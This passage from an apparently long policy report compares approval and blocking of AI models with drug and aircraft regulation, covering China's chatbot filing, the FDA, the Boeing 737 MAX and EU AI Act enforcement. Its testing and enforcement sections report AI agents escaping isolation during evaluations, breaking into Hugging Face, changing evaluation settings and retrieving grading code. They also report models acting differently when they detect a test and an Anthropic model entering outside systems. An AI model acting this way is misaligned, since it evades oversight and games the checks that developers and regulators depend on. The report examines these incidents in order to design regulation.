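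A month without ChatGPT could hardly have caused such a large fall by itself. If a company is worth 15 times its annual profit, losing a whole month's profit would lower its value by about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, or something else may have hurt the same companies that month. If fear explains the fall, a regulator can reduce the cost of a block by announcing early what the developer must do to have it lifted, as the Garante did after 12 days.

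In *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues later found a more direct effect of the block. While it was in force, Italian financial analysts used AI less and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company.

### How a chatbot gets approved in China

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Regulators interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots.

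The company first assesses its own service and sends the results, details of its training data and its test questions to the provincial office of the CAC. Provincial officials then test the model themselves, and the national office reviews the case. In practice, the company has to wait until the CAC accepts the "filing", so the process is more than the simple notification its name suggests.

A technical committee set out the tests in February 2024. The later national standard grew out of that document, according to CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, a translation from Georgetown University. The 2024 version has these main pass marks:

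| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Without the limit on unnecessary refusals, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The chatbot has to answer some questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and its answers have to be acceptable.

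The Measures set no deadline for a decision. The first chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect in August 2023, but later applicants have often waited months. An employee of a Hangzhou company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for reasons that were never clear, and that the whole process took months. The CAC publishes a list of approved services, but not how many it has rejected or how long each applicant waited.

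The number of approvals has grown quickly. The CAC had accepted 64 services by December 2023 (Cui, 2025) and 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). It added 48 in January and February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 in March and April, which brings the total to 868. Companies that build an application on a model already on the list can use a simpler local registration, so thousands of small products don't need a full assessment.

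China enforces the rule through takedowns as well as fines. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) explains that the CAC can take down public services that have not filed and that app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it. Because app stores and internet companies carry out these checks, the CAC depends less on a developer's cooperation than the Garante did with DeepSeek. The Measures also allow the CAC to have foreign services blocked.

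### What Chinese officials test for

The 2024 document lists 31 risks, mostly about what a chatbot might write. They include undermining state power or national unity, violence, pornography, discrimination, false health information, and violations of privacy or copyright. It also urges companies to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malicious software or help make biological and chemical weapons, but sets no test or pass mark for these abilities.

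China's pass marks would be far too low for catastrophic risks. A chatbot can pass with unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 general questions, which may be tolerable if those answers are rude or inaccurate. The same pass mark would be useless for testing whether a chatbot gives working instructions for a biological weapon. China has shown that a government can process hundreds of applications for AI approval, but not that it can judge catastrophic risk as quickly.

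China's approval process has also shown how easily a government can use approval for censorship. The procedure that keeps fraudulent or pornographic chatbots off the market also keeps out any that would criticize the Communist Party freely. The Garante can act only on breaches of data protection law, which is a narrower power, but it still had wide discretion over which chatbots to block. Most chatbots in 2023 made false statements about people and had been trained on personal data without those people's permission, yet the Garante chose to block ChatGPT. A legislature that wants a regulator to block models only for catastrophic risk would have to write that limit into the law and let a court enforce it.

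Neither country's controls fully cover the model itself. China's Measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a developer can use a model internally without this approval. The Measures also don't clearly cover publishing a model's weights, because they regulate services that generate content for the public, and a downloadable file may not count as one. A company that used the weights to run a public chatbot in China would need to file.

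DeepSeek's chatbot is on the CAC's list of accepted services, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), but has been under a blocking order in Italy since January 2025. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before that order. Italians could download them and run the model on their own computers without sending DeepSeek any personal data, so the Garante's order did not cover this use.

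## How approval of drugs and aircraft compares with approval of AI models

A frontier AI regulator's job is closer to that of drug and aircraft regulators, who judge whether a product might kill people, than to that of Chinese officials, who mostly check what a chatbot writes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), and wants rules modeled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Drug and aircraft approval has existed for decades, and some of its failures are well documented.

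### Two ways to get an approval wrong

A regulator that approves products can err by admitting a harmful product or by delaying or rejecting a good one. More testing reduces both errors but takes time, and people go without the good products while they wait. If the regulator raises its standard without gathering more evidence, it admits fewer harmful products but also keeps out more good ones.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 AI models, of which ten are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. A regulator that blocks every flagged model would block nine dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, so roughly five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If blocking a safe model costs $1 billion, the policy is still worthwhile if a dangerous model would do more than about $5.5 billion of harm on average. A high share of mistaken blocks therefore doesn't by itself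 show that a regulator is too strict.

Regulators get more blame for approving a harmful product than for blocking a good one. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), quotes a commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves US medicines. The commissioner complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticize drug approvals, but that the agency could not find one that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. Journalists can interview someone injured by an approved drug, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if a company had developed a different drug. An AI regulator would hear more about its mistaken blocks than the FDA does, because the developer of a finished model can afford lawyers and lobbyists. It would hear much less about models that small companies never started.

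### What the 1962 drug law cost

Under a 1938 law, an American company could sell a new drug unless the FDA rejected its application within a fixed period of at most 180 days. Congress changed this in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe. From then on, a company had to wait for FDA approval, however long that took, and prove that the drug was effective as well as safe.

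In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman found that the number of new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient never sold before) fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate what would have happened without the 1962 law, he built a statistical model from earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already invented. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

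The law could still have helped patients if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs would have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but demand barely changed over four years. He concluded that consumers were losing $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved far less by avoiding ineffective drugs. The net effect was like a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion they spent on medicines each year.

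FDA officials disputed this before a Senate subcommittee in 1973. They pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962 and said the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman's model had allowed for the earlier decline, and he replied that the FDA's list of important drugs was subjective. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the hearings, raised the more serious problem that sales are a poor measure of a drug's value if doctors often prescribe badly. A doctor who sees a few dozen patients on a drug may not be able to tell whether it works, even after four years.

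Peltzman also checked reviews by experts for the American Medical Association, who had doubts about 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960 to 1962 but only nine of the 94 from 1964 to 1970. That suggests the law kept out some bad drugs, although Peltzman calculated that wasted spending was about as large a share of the benefits in both periods. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a later reply to Peltzman, argues that without a regulator to judge trial quality, companies that run cheap, poor trials would drive out those that run good ones. Doctors would then have less reliable evidence about every drug.

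Even experts can struggle to say which products a regulator has wrongly kept off the market. Nelson pressed Peltzman to name one valuable drug that was available in Britain but not in the United States. Peltzman, who had mentioned the heart drug practolol, answered that his argument did not depend on a list. Britain withdrew practolol from general use in the mid-1970s because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

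Peltzman's figures may not be a reliable basis for estimating the cost of approving AI models. He sets drug safety aside and compares the 1962 law with an earlier system in which the FDA could already block unsafe drugs. Much of the cost may have come from proving that drugs worked, whereas AI proposals concentrate on safety. The lack of a deadline and the growth in paperwork are more relevant to AI. According to Seidman, one manufacturer submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938 and more than 72,000 for the anesthetic ketamine in 1968. An AI start-up like Company B could not afford to prepare an application of that size.

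### Faster reviews and dangerous drugs

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to fund faster reviews, and the agency has promised to decide most applications by a deadline. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that the change was worth $18 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies together, equivalent to 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They calculated an extreme upper limit of about 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

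A single drug could reverse that conclusion, because the upper limit on harm relies on side effects that doctors, patients and companies chose to report, and most go unreported. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. In a 2005 paper in *The Lancet*, FDA safety official David Graham and colleagues compared the medical records of people taking different painkillers and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of the lower number were fatal and each death shortened a life by 16 years, the loss would exceed 600,000 years of life, about twice the highest estimate of the years saved by faster review. But nobody knows whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market.

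Deadlines may lead to hasty decisions. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter compared drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with other drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. After the FDA found errors in the data, Carpenter published corrected figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008). Of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline, 15% later received the most serious safety warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 others. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, criticized a follow-up study by Carpenter's team for further data errors and for leaving out obvious alternative explanations. Riskier drugs may take longer to review, so more of them would reach the deadline.

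Regulators also need a way to approve products faster in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. The nearest equivalent in AI might be a model that finds and repairs security flaws while attackers are exploiting them.

### How strict the standard should be

The FDA usually requires trial results strong enough that an ineffective drug would pass only 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the threshold for each of 25 deadly diseases that would minimize the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. For pancreatic cancer it was 23.9% to 27.8%, roughly ten times the FDA's usual threshold. For prostate cancer it was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the usual threshold.

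In an earlier draft, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), Montazerhodjat and Lo explain where the difference comes from. They scored the burden of each disease from 0 to 1, based on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05, while the side effects of treatment scored 0.07 for every drug. Rejecting a drug that works against pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one. For prostate cancer, approving a useless drug is slightly worse than rejecting one that works.

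These results depend heavily on the assumptions. A useless cancer drug can have much worse side effects than the average treatment, and would justify a stricter threshold. The calculation also assumes that half of all drugs entering such trials work. If only a tenth did, more of the drugs that passed would be useless, and the best threshold would again be stricter.

The same reasoning favors a strict standard for an AI model that might help someone make a pathogen. A dying patient who chooses to take an unproven drug bears most of the harm if the choice is bad, but an epidemic may kill people who never used the model that helped cause it. For lesser harms, such as false statements from a chatbot, a regulator could accept many more errors in exchange for earlier release.

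### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s, it applied for approval of the plane as a changed version of the existing aircraft. Under FAA rules, the changed parts generally had to meet current standards, while many unchanged parts could meet older ones. Airlines would save money if pilots who already flew the 737 needed little new training. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

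The new plane had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail's control surface about four times as far as first planned, and some FAA officials who needed to know about the change did not find out. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. The manuals and training for airline pilots did not mention MCAS.

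The FAA had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The House committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure from management. An international panel that reviewed the approval in 2019 found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it independently. The panel also criticized regulators for assessing changes one at a time instead of asking how they affected the whole aircraft.

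The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading caused the plane's MCAS software to push down the nose of a Lion Air flight repeatedly, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, a similar failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. China grounded the MAX the next day, Europe followed a day later, and the FAA grounded it on 13 March. The FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020, about 20 months later.

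An AI developer could benefit in the same way from presenting a new model as an update. Small changes can combine to create a danger that no single change would cause, and a change meant to help a product meet safety rules can itself be dangerous. A regulator that accepted tests of only the changed parts of a model could miss these dangers.

An AI regulator would find it hard to avoid delegating tests to developers, because they have most of the experts and computing power. Independent evaluators would help, but a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can also pressure that evaluator. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gave the FAA a say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. An AI law could include both rules, but neither would help if the regulator had too few experts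 to understand what developers disclosed.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX stopped nearly 400 aircraft within days, but only after 346 people had died. By January 2020 Boeing expected the crisis to cost it more than $18 billion. A year later it settled a criminal charge over its deception with a penalty of $243.6 million, about 0.3% of its 2019 revenue and one seventy-fifth of the estimated cost of the crisis. Boeing also agreed to compensate airlines and victims' families. If a manufacturer had foreseen these amounts, the risk of a long grounding would have given it a much stronger reason than the penalty to disclose how MCAS worked.

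Boeing could resume selling the MAX after 20 months because airlines keep planes for decades. A frontier model may be out of date in less than a year, so a 20-month block would amount to a permanent ban. A developer therefore has more reason than Boeing did to fight a block or to start again with a new model.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

A developer may update a model every few weeks. Requiring a full review of every update would delay security fixes as well as new features. But if updates never needed a full review, a developer could get approval for a weak model and then train it to be much more capable.

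European rules use computation to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes responsible for a new model if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original developer trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's duties continue. Companies can usually measure computation and plan around the threshold.

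However, computation is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, another company could use almost 10^26 more to teach it to hack without crossing the one-third threshold. That is nearly enough computation to train, from scratch, a model that US definitions would count as frontier. Removing a model's safeguards can take far less computation, and may increase the danger to the public more than months of further training.

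The US bills instead refer to a "substantial modification". Under the FRONTIER Act, the computation used in such modifications would count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations, and developers would have to publish a new report before deploying a substantially modified frontier model. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would give officials 180 days to write the criteria. The criteria could include changes in what a model can do as well as the computation used. Until officials finished, developers would not know which updates counted, and companies could challenge the criteria in court.

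Both tests can miss changes that involve no training. A developer can give an existing model internet access, let it work for days instead of minutes, or connect it to a laboratory robot. The weights stay the same, but the system can do more harm. To catch such changes, a law could require a short set of standard tests for every significant update to the model or its tools, and a full review only if the results worsened by a set amount. This would cost less than repeated approvals, but it would work only if the short tests covered the right dangers.

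An order blocking a release could cover every model derived from the blocked one until the developer showed that it had removed the danger. This would stop the developer from evading the block with a small change. The developer might still use the blocked model's answers to train a separate model, so the order would have to mention that too.

### Harm before release

Thalidomide harmed Americans even though the FDA had kept it off the market. The rules then let the manufacturer give the drug to doctors as an experiment with almost no supervision. Seidman reports that the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. In response, the 1962 law also required companies to submit a plan to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and let the agency stop a trial.

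The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, over which California is suing OpenAI, also happened during testing, while OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of unreleased AI agents. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. OpenAI also said that five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

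A block on release could not have prevented any of this. Requiring approval might even make such incidents more common, because developers would have to run more tests for dangerous capabilities before applying. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have barred some dangerous internal use, but it exempted testing. To prevent another break-in, a law would have to set rules for the tests, such as keeping agents off the internet and having someone able to stop them at once.

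Developers may also decide to keep their most dangerous models for themselves. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the stronger models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Staff could still lose control of it, someone could steal it, and the developer could use it to build an even stronger successor.

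Supporters of release blocks can reply that the law could also cover internal use, as some US bills would. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, for example, could restrict development and internal use. That would close the legal gap, but such an order is harder to enforce than a ban on release. Customers notice when a company releases a forbidden model, but to detect internal use, a regulator needs reports from employees, inspectors with access to the company's computers, or automatic records that the company cannot easily alter.

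Approval for internal use would also require many more decisions. Suppose a developer releases five models a year but tests 200 versions internally, and each review takes 20 days of an expert's time. Reviewing only the releases would take 100 working days a year, while reviewing every version would take 4,000, the work of about 18 full-time experts for one company. The reviews would also slow safety research, since researchers need access to dangerous models to learn how to control them. Inspectors would see valuable trade secrets, so a spy or thief could target the regulator instead of the developer.

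Drug regulation offers a less burdensome approach. The FDA reviews the plan for a clinical trial but doesn't approve every compound that chemists make in the lab. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's plan for containing and monitoring experimental models, and require a separate review only before the developer gave a model internet access or let it work on its successor. The developer could experiment freely within the plan, but officials would have to check that the containment worked in practice.

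### Weights that nobody can recall

Regulators could ground the 737 MAX because they knew where the planes were, and Merck could take Vioxx out of pharmacies. Nobody can recall published weights, and people with copies can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

A mistaken approval can do much more harm if the developer publishes the model's weights, because it can't recall them. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 million of harm a day. If the developer offers it only as a paid service and shuts it down when the danger is discovered after 90 days, the harm is $900 million. If the weights are public and the harm continues for five years, the total is about $18 billion, or 20 times as much. If the benefits of release are the same, a regulator should therefore accept only about a twentieth of the risk for open weights that it would for a paid service.

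A developer could therefore offer paid access first and publish the weights after several months without serious problems. Paid use would reveal some failures that testing had missed. But the wait would delay researchers and small companies that need to run or modify a model on their own computers. The regulator would also learn little from paid access about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards, so somebody would have to test that separately before the weights were published.

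### Tests with unknown error rates

Clinical trials measure both kinds of error, so the drug studies can weigh one against the other. Researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo and decide in advance what counts as success. A typical trial has a 2.5% chance of passing a useless drug and about an 80% chance of detecting one that works as well as hoped. But a statistical consultant to the FDA told Seidman that none of the drug tests he examined would pass if the agency applied the highest standards.

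AI evaluators rarely know either error rate. They cannot let a model help build a real biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory tasks. A model may do well on these and still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon, or do badly because the evaluators did not know how to get the best from it. Some models also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. An aircraft cannot do this, although its pilot may fly more carefully during a flight test.

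Testing for rare failures also takes many attempts. If a model refuses all of 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, testers can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 0.3%, which would still allow up to 3,000 harmful answers per million such requests. Attackers don't choose requests at random. They reword them until one works and then share it, so the real failure rate could be far higher than 0.3%.

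Aircraft engineers face a similar problem. They aim for a catastrophic failure rate of less than one in a billion flight hours, which no test program could measure directly, so they combine the measured reliability of individual parts with an understanding of how those parts interact. Boeing's analysis of MCAS went wrong partly because the company assumed pilots would quickly recognize a malfunction and respond correctly. Researchers understand much less about how the parts of a frontier model produce its behavior, so they cannot yet calculate its overall failure rate this way.

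A regulator could start to measure the errors of AI tests by hiding known weaknesses or abilities in some models and checking how often evaluators find them. If evaluators missed four out of ten, the regulator would know that a pass was weak evidence of safety. It could then require better tests or restrict a model's use even after it passed.

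## The EU AI Act: both powers in one law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, combines a power to take AI models off the European market with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. The European Commission has been able to use both against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. These developers must document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

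The risks include chemical and biological attacks, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The law firm Freshfields notes that only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Having a single enforcer should prevent disputes like the one that led a Rome court to annul Italy's fine on OpenAI.

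### From a request for information to a recall

Article 91 of the Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for its documentation and anything else needed to judge whether the developer is obeying the Act. The request must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

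If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation and require the developer to give them access to the model, including its source code.

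The release block is in Article 93, under which the Commission can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A restriction might limit the model to vetted customers. A withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also disables what customers already have. A recall would mean cutting off access if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but would achieve little for open weights.

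Article 93 seems to set a lower standard of evidence for removing a model than for making it safer. Before requiring a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found a "serious and substantiated concern". To order a withdrawal or recall, it only has to meet the general condition that the measure is "necessary and appropriate". This wording might let officials act on an incident report when there is no time for an evaluation. A developer would argue that EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so the harsher measure should need at least as much evidence. No court has ruled on this yet.

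Article 93 also does not expressly limit withdrawals to models whose developers have broken a rule. This may rarely matter in practice, since the developer of a very dangerous model has probably failed in its duty to reduce the risk.

Before using any of these powers, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. For example, the developer of a model that is good at hacking could agree to sell it only to verified security companies. The Commission would get a result sooner than through a contested order, and the developer would have more influence over the remedy.

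### Release without permission

Under the Act, developers can release a frontier model without first getting the Commission's approval, though some news reports make it sound otherwise. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which could suggest that every frontier model must first pass an official test. Article 92 permits evaluations but does not require developers to submit a model or wait for a result. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computation threshold, but can release the model without waiting for a reply.

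Article 93 therefore creates a power to issue agency orders. Unlike California's attorney general, the Commission does not need to persuade a judge first.

The voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, gives the Commission earlier information but no veto. Developers that sign it promise to write a safety report on each model with systemic risk before releasing it, and to share the report with the AI Office. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign, so it must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

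In an emergency, the Commission can try to stop a model before it reaches the market. On 20 July 2026 it adopted procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that allow interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. To impose them, the Commission needs a "prima facie" finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning the evidence looks sufficient before a full investigation.

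A developer might challenge this power in court. EU competition law, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act all provide for interim measures in legislation, but the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models do not mention them. They appear only in rules that the Commission wrote under its authority to set the details of evaluations and fine proceedings, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted. The Act's list of offences that can lead to a fine also omits disobeying an interim measure, so to be sure it could fine a developer, the Commission might have to request the same restriction again under Article 93.

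These blocks apply only to the EU market. A developer could keep selling a withdrawn model in the United States, and some Europeans would reach it through VPNs, as Italians tried to do when they lost access to ChatGPT.

### How the fine enforces the block

The maximum fine under Article 101 is 3% of the developer's worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two amounts are equal at a revenue of €500 million, so the fixed sum is the ceiling for smaller companies. The Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently in one of these ways:

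- It broke the Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- It ignored a request for information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.
- It refused to give access to a model for an evaluation.
- It failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.

The Commission can therefore fine a developer for obstructing an evaluation even if the model turns out to be safe. It can also fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a model. Its power to block a model depends on this threat, because Article 93 only allows the Commission to "request" a withdrawal. Neither article provides for prison, which Italian law allowed for anyone who disobeyed the order against ChatGPT.

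The threat of a fine works better for short blocks than for long ones. Suppose the Commission asks Company A, the hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, to withdraw a model that earns it $200 million a month in Europe after costs. The maximum fine is $1.5 billion, the same amount Company A would lose by obeying for seven and a half months. If it expected a longer block and only one fine, it would save money by refusing. Seven and a half months could be most of the period in which a frontier model makes money.

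Daily penalties would solve this problem, but the Act doesn't clearly provide for them. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when it lists the factors that determine the amount, but it neither authorizes such payments nor sets a rate. The Commission could perhaps treat continued refusal as a new offence and impose another fine, but the developer would surely contest it. A company that openly defied a safety order might also lose banks and public bodies as customers.

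When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the offence, whether the amount is proportionate, and any commitments the developer made during a dialogue or under the code of practice. Article 101 gives no formula for turning these factors into a sum, so companies will have to infer the usual rate from the first few decisions, as with the Digital Markets Act.

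Companies could also dispute whose revenue counts. Freshfields describes the ceiling as 3% of the whole group's revenue, but Article 101 refers to the revenue of "providers". The article on other AI fines uses "undertaking", which in EU competition law can cover a parent company and its subsidiaries. A conglomerate whose laboratory sells little would have reason to argue that only the laboratory's revenue counts.

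Article 99 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, sets fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue for practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring. Some commentary wrongly applies this better-known 7% ceiling to frontier models. A frontier developer could face it for engaging in a banned practice itself, but not for neglecting its duty to assess a model's risks. For Company A, the ceiling would be $3.5 billion for a banned practice and $1.5 billion for neglecting that duty.

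The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For an order to withdraw a model, it can review only whether the order was lawful and cannot replace it with a different one. Challenging the order does not suspend it. The developer would have to request a suspension separately and show that waiting for judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm.

### What investigators can see

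The Commission published a draft of its procedural rules in March 2026, four months before it adopted them. PPC Land (2026) describes the draft and the first responses to a public consultation. One provision of the draft let the Commission demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, including to its weights and the computers that run it.

AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, objected that this standard would vary from one developer to another. A company that lets every engineer copy the weights would have to give the Commission more access than a company that restricts them to a few people. The association wanted to limit the Commission's access to what was necessary and proportionate. It also complained that developers could not contest the terms before having to comply, which it thought might breach the right to an effective legal remedy.

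The Commission kept employee-level access in the final rules but made clear that this level is not an upper limit, so a developer can't keep officials out by restricting its own staff. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which partly answers the association's first complaint. The rules still contain no special procedure for contesting the terms in advance. A developer can ask for more time or go to court, but it has to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspends the decision.

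The Commission can also require a developer to turn off logs of what the evaluators do. This stops the developer from copying the test questions and training its model to pass. But logs also help a developer detect theft of its model's weights, which the Act requires it to protect. The draft rules would have let the Commission require developers to remove logs as well as disable them. The final rules mention only disabling them, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation.

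Outside experts who work for the Commission must be independent of AI developers. The Commission has to consider any contracts between an expert and a developer over at least the previous 12 months. It may have trouble finding independent experts who know frontier models well, since developers are the main source of access to the models and of paid work. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will have to weigh independence against experience.

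### How a developer can defend itself

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The final rules give developers at least 21 days to respond, up from 14 in the draft. The reply can't exceed 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

After receiving the findings, the developer can see the documents cited in them, with confidential parts removed. Only outside lawyers and experts can see the rest of the file unredacted, and they can't share it with the developer. This protects rivals' trade secrets, but it could make a technical defence harder, because an engineer who helped train the model might spot a mistake in a test that an outside expert would miss.

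Developers also have the right to respond before the Commission restricts a model. According to a passage of the Act reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, they have the same procedural rights as companies under the EU's general rules on product inspections. Those rules normally give companies at least ten working days to respond, but an authority can act sooner when the danger is urgent. A non-urgent block could therefore take effect within weeks if officials had already gathered the evidence.

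Fines can come much later, because the Commission has five years from the end of an offence to impose one. Each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting time in court.

### What the AI Office has done so far

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to provide Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said that once officials' powers began, they would obtain access to Mythos if they needed it. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández.

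The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. Some requests concerned safety and others copyright, and the Office paid particular attention to companies that had avoided voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data.

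The Commission soon had specific cases to pursue. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. On 11 September, spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

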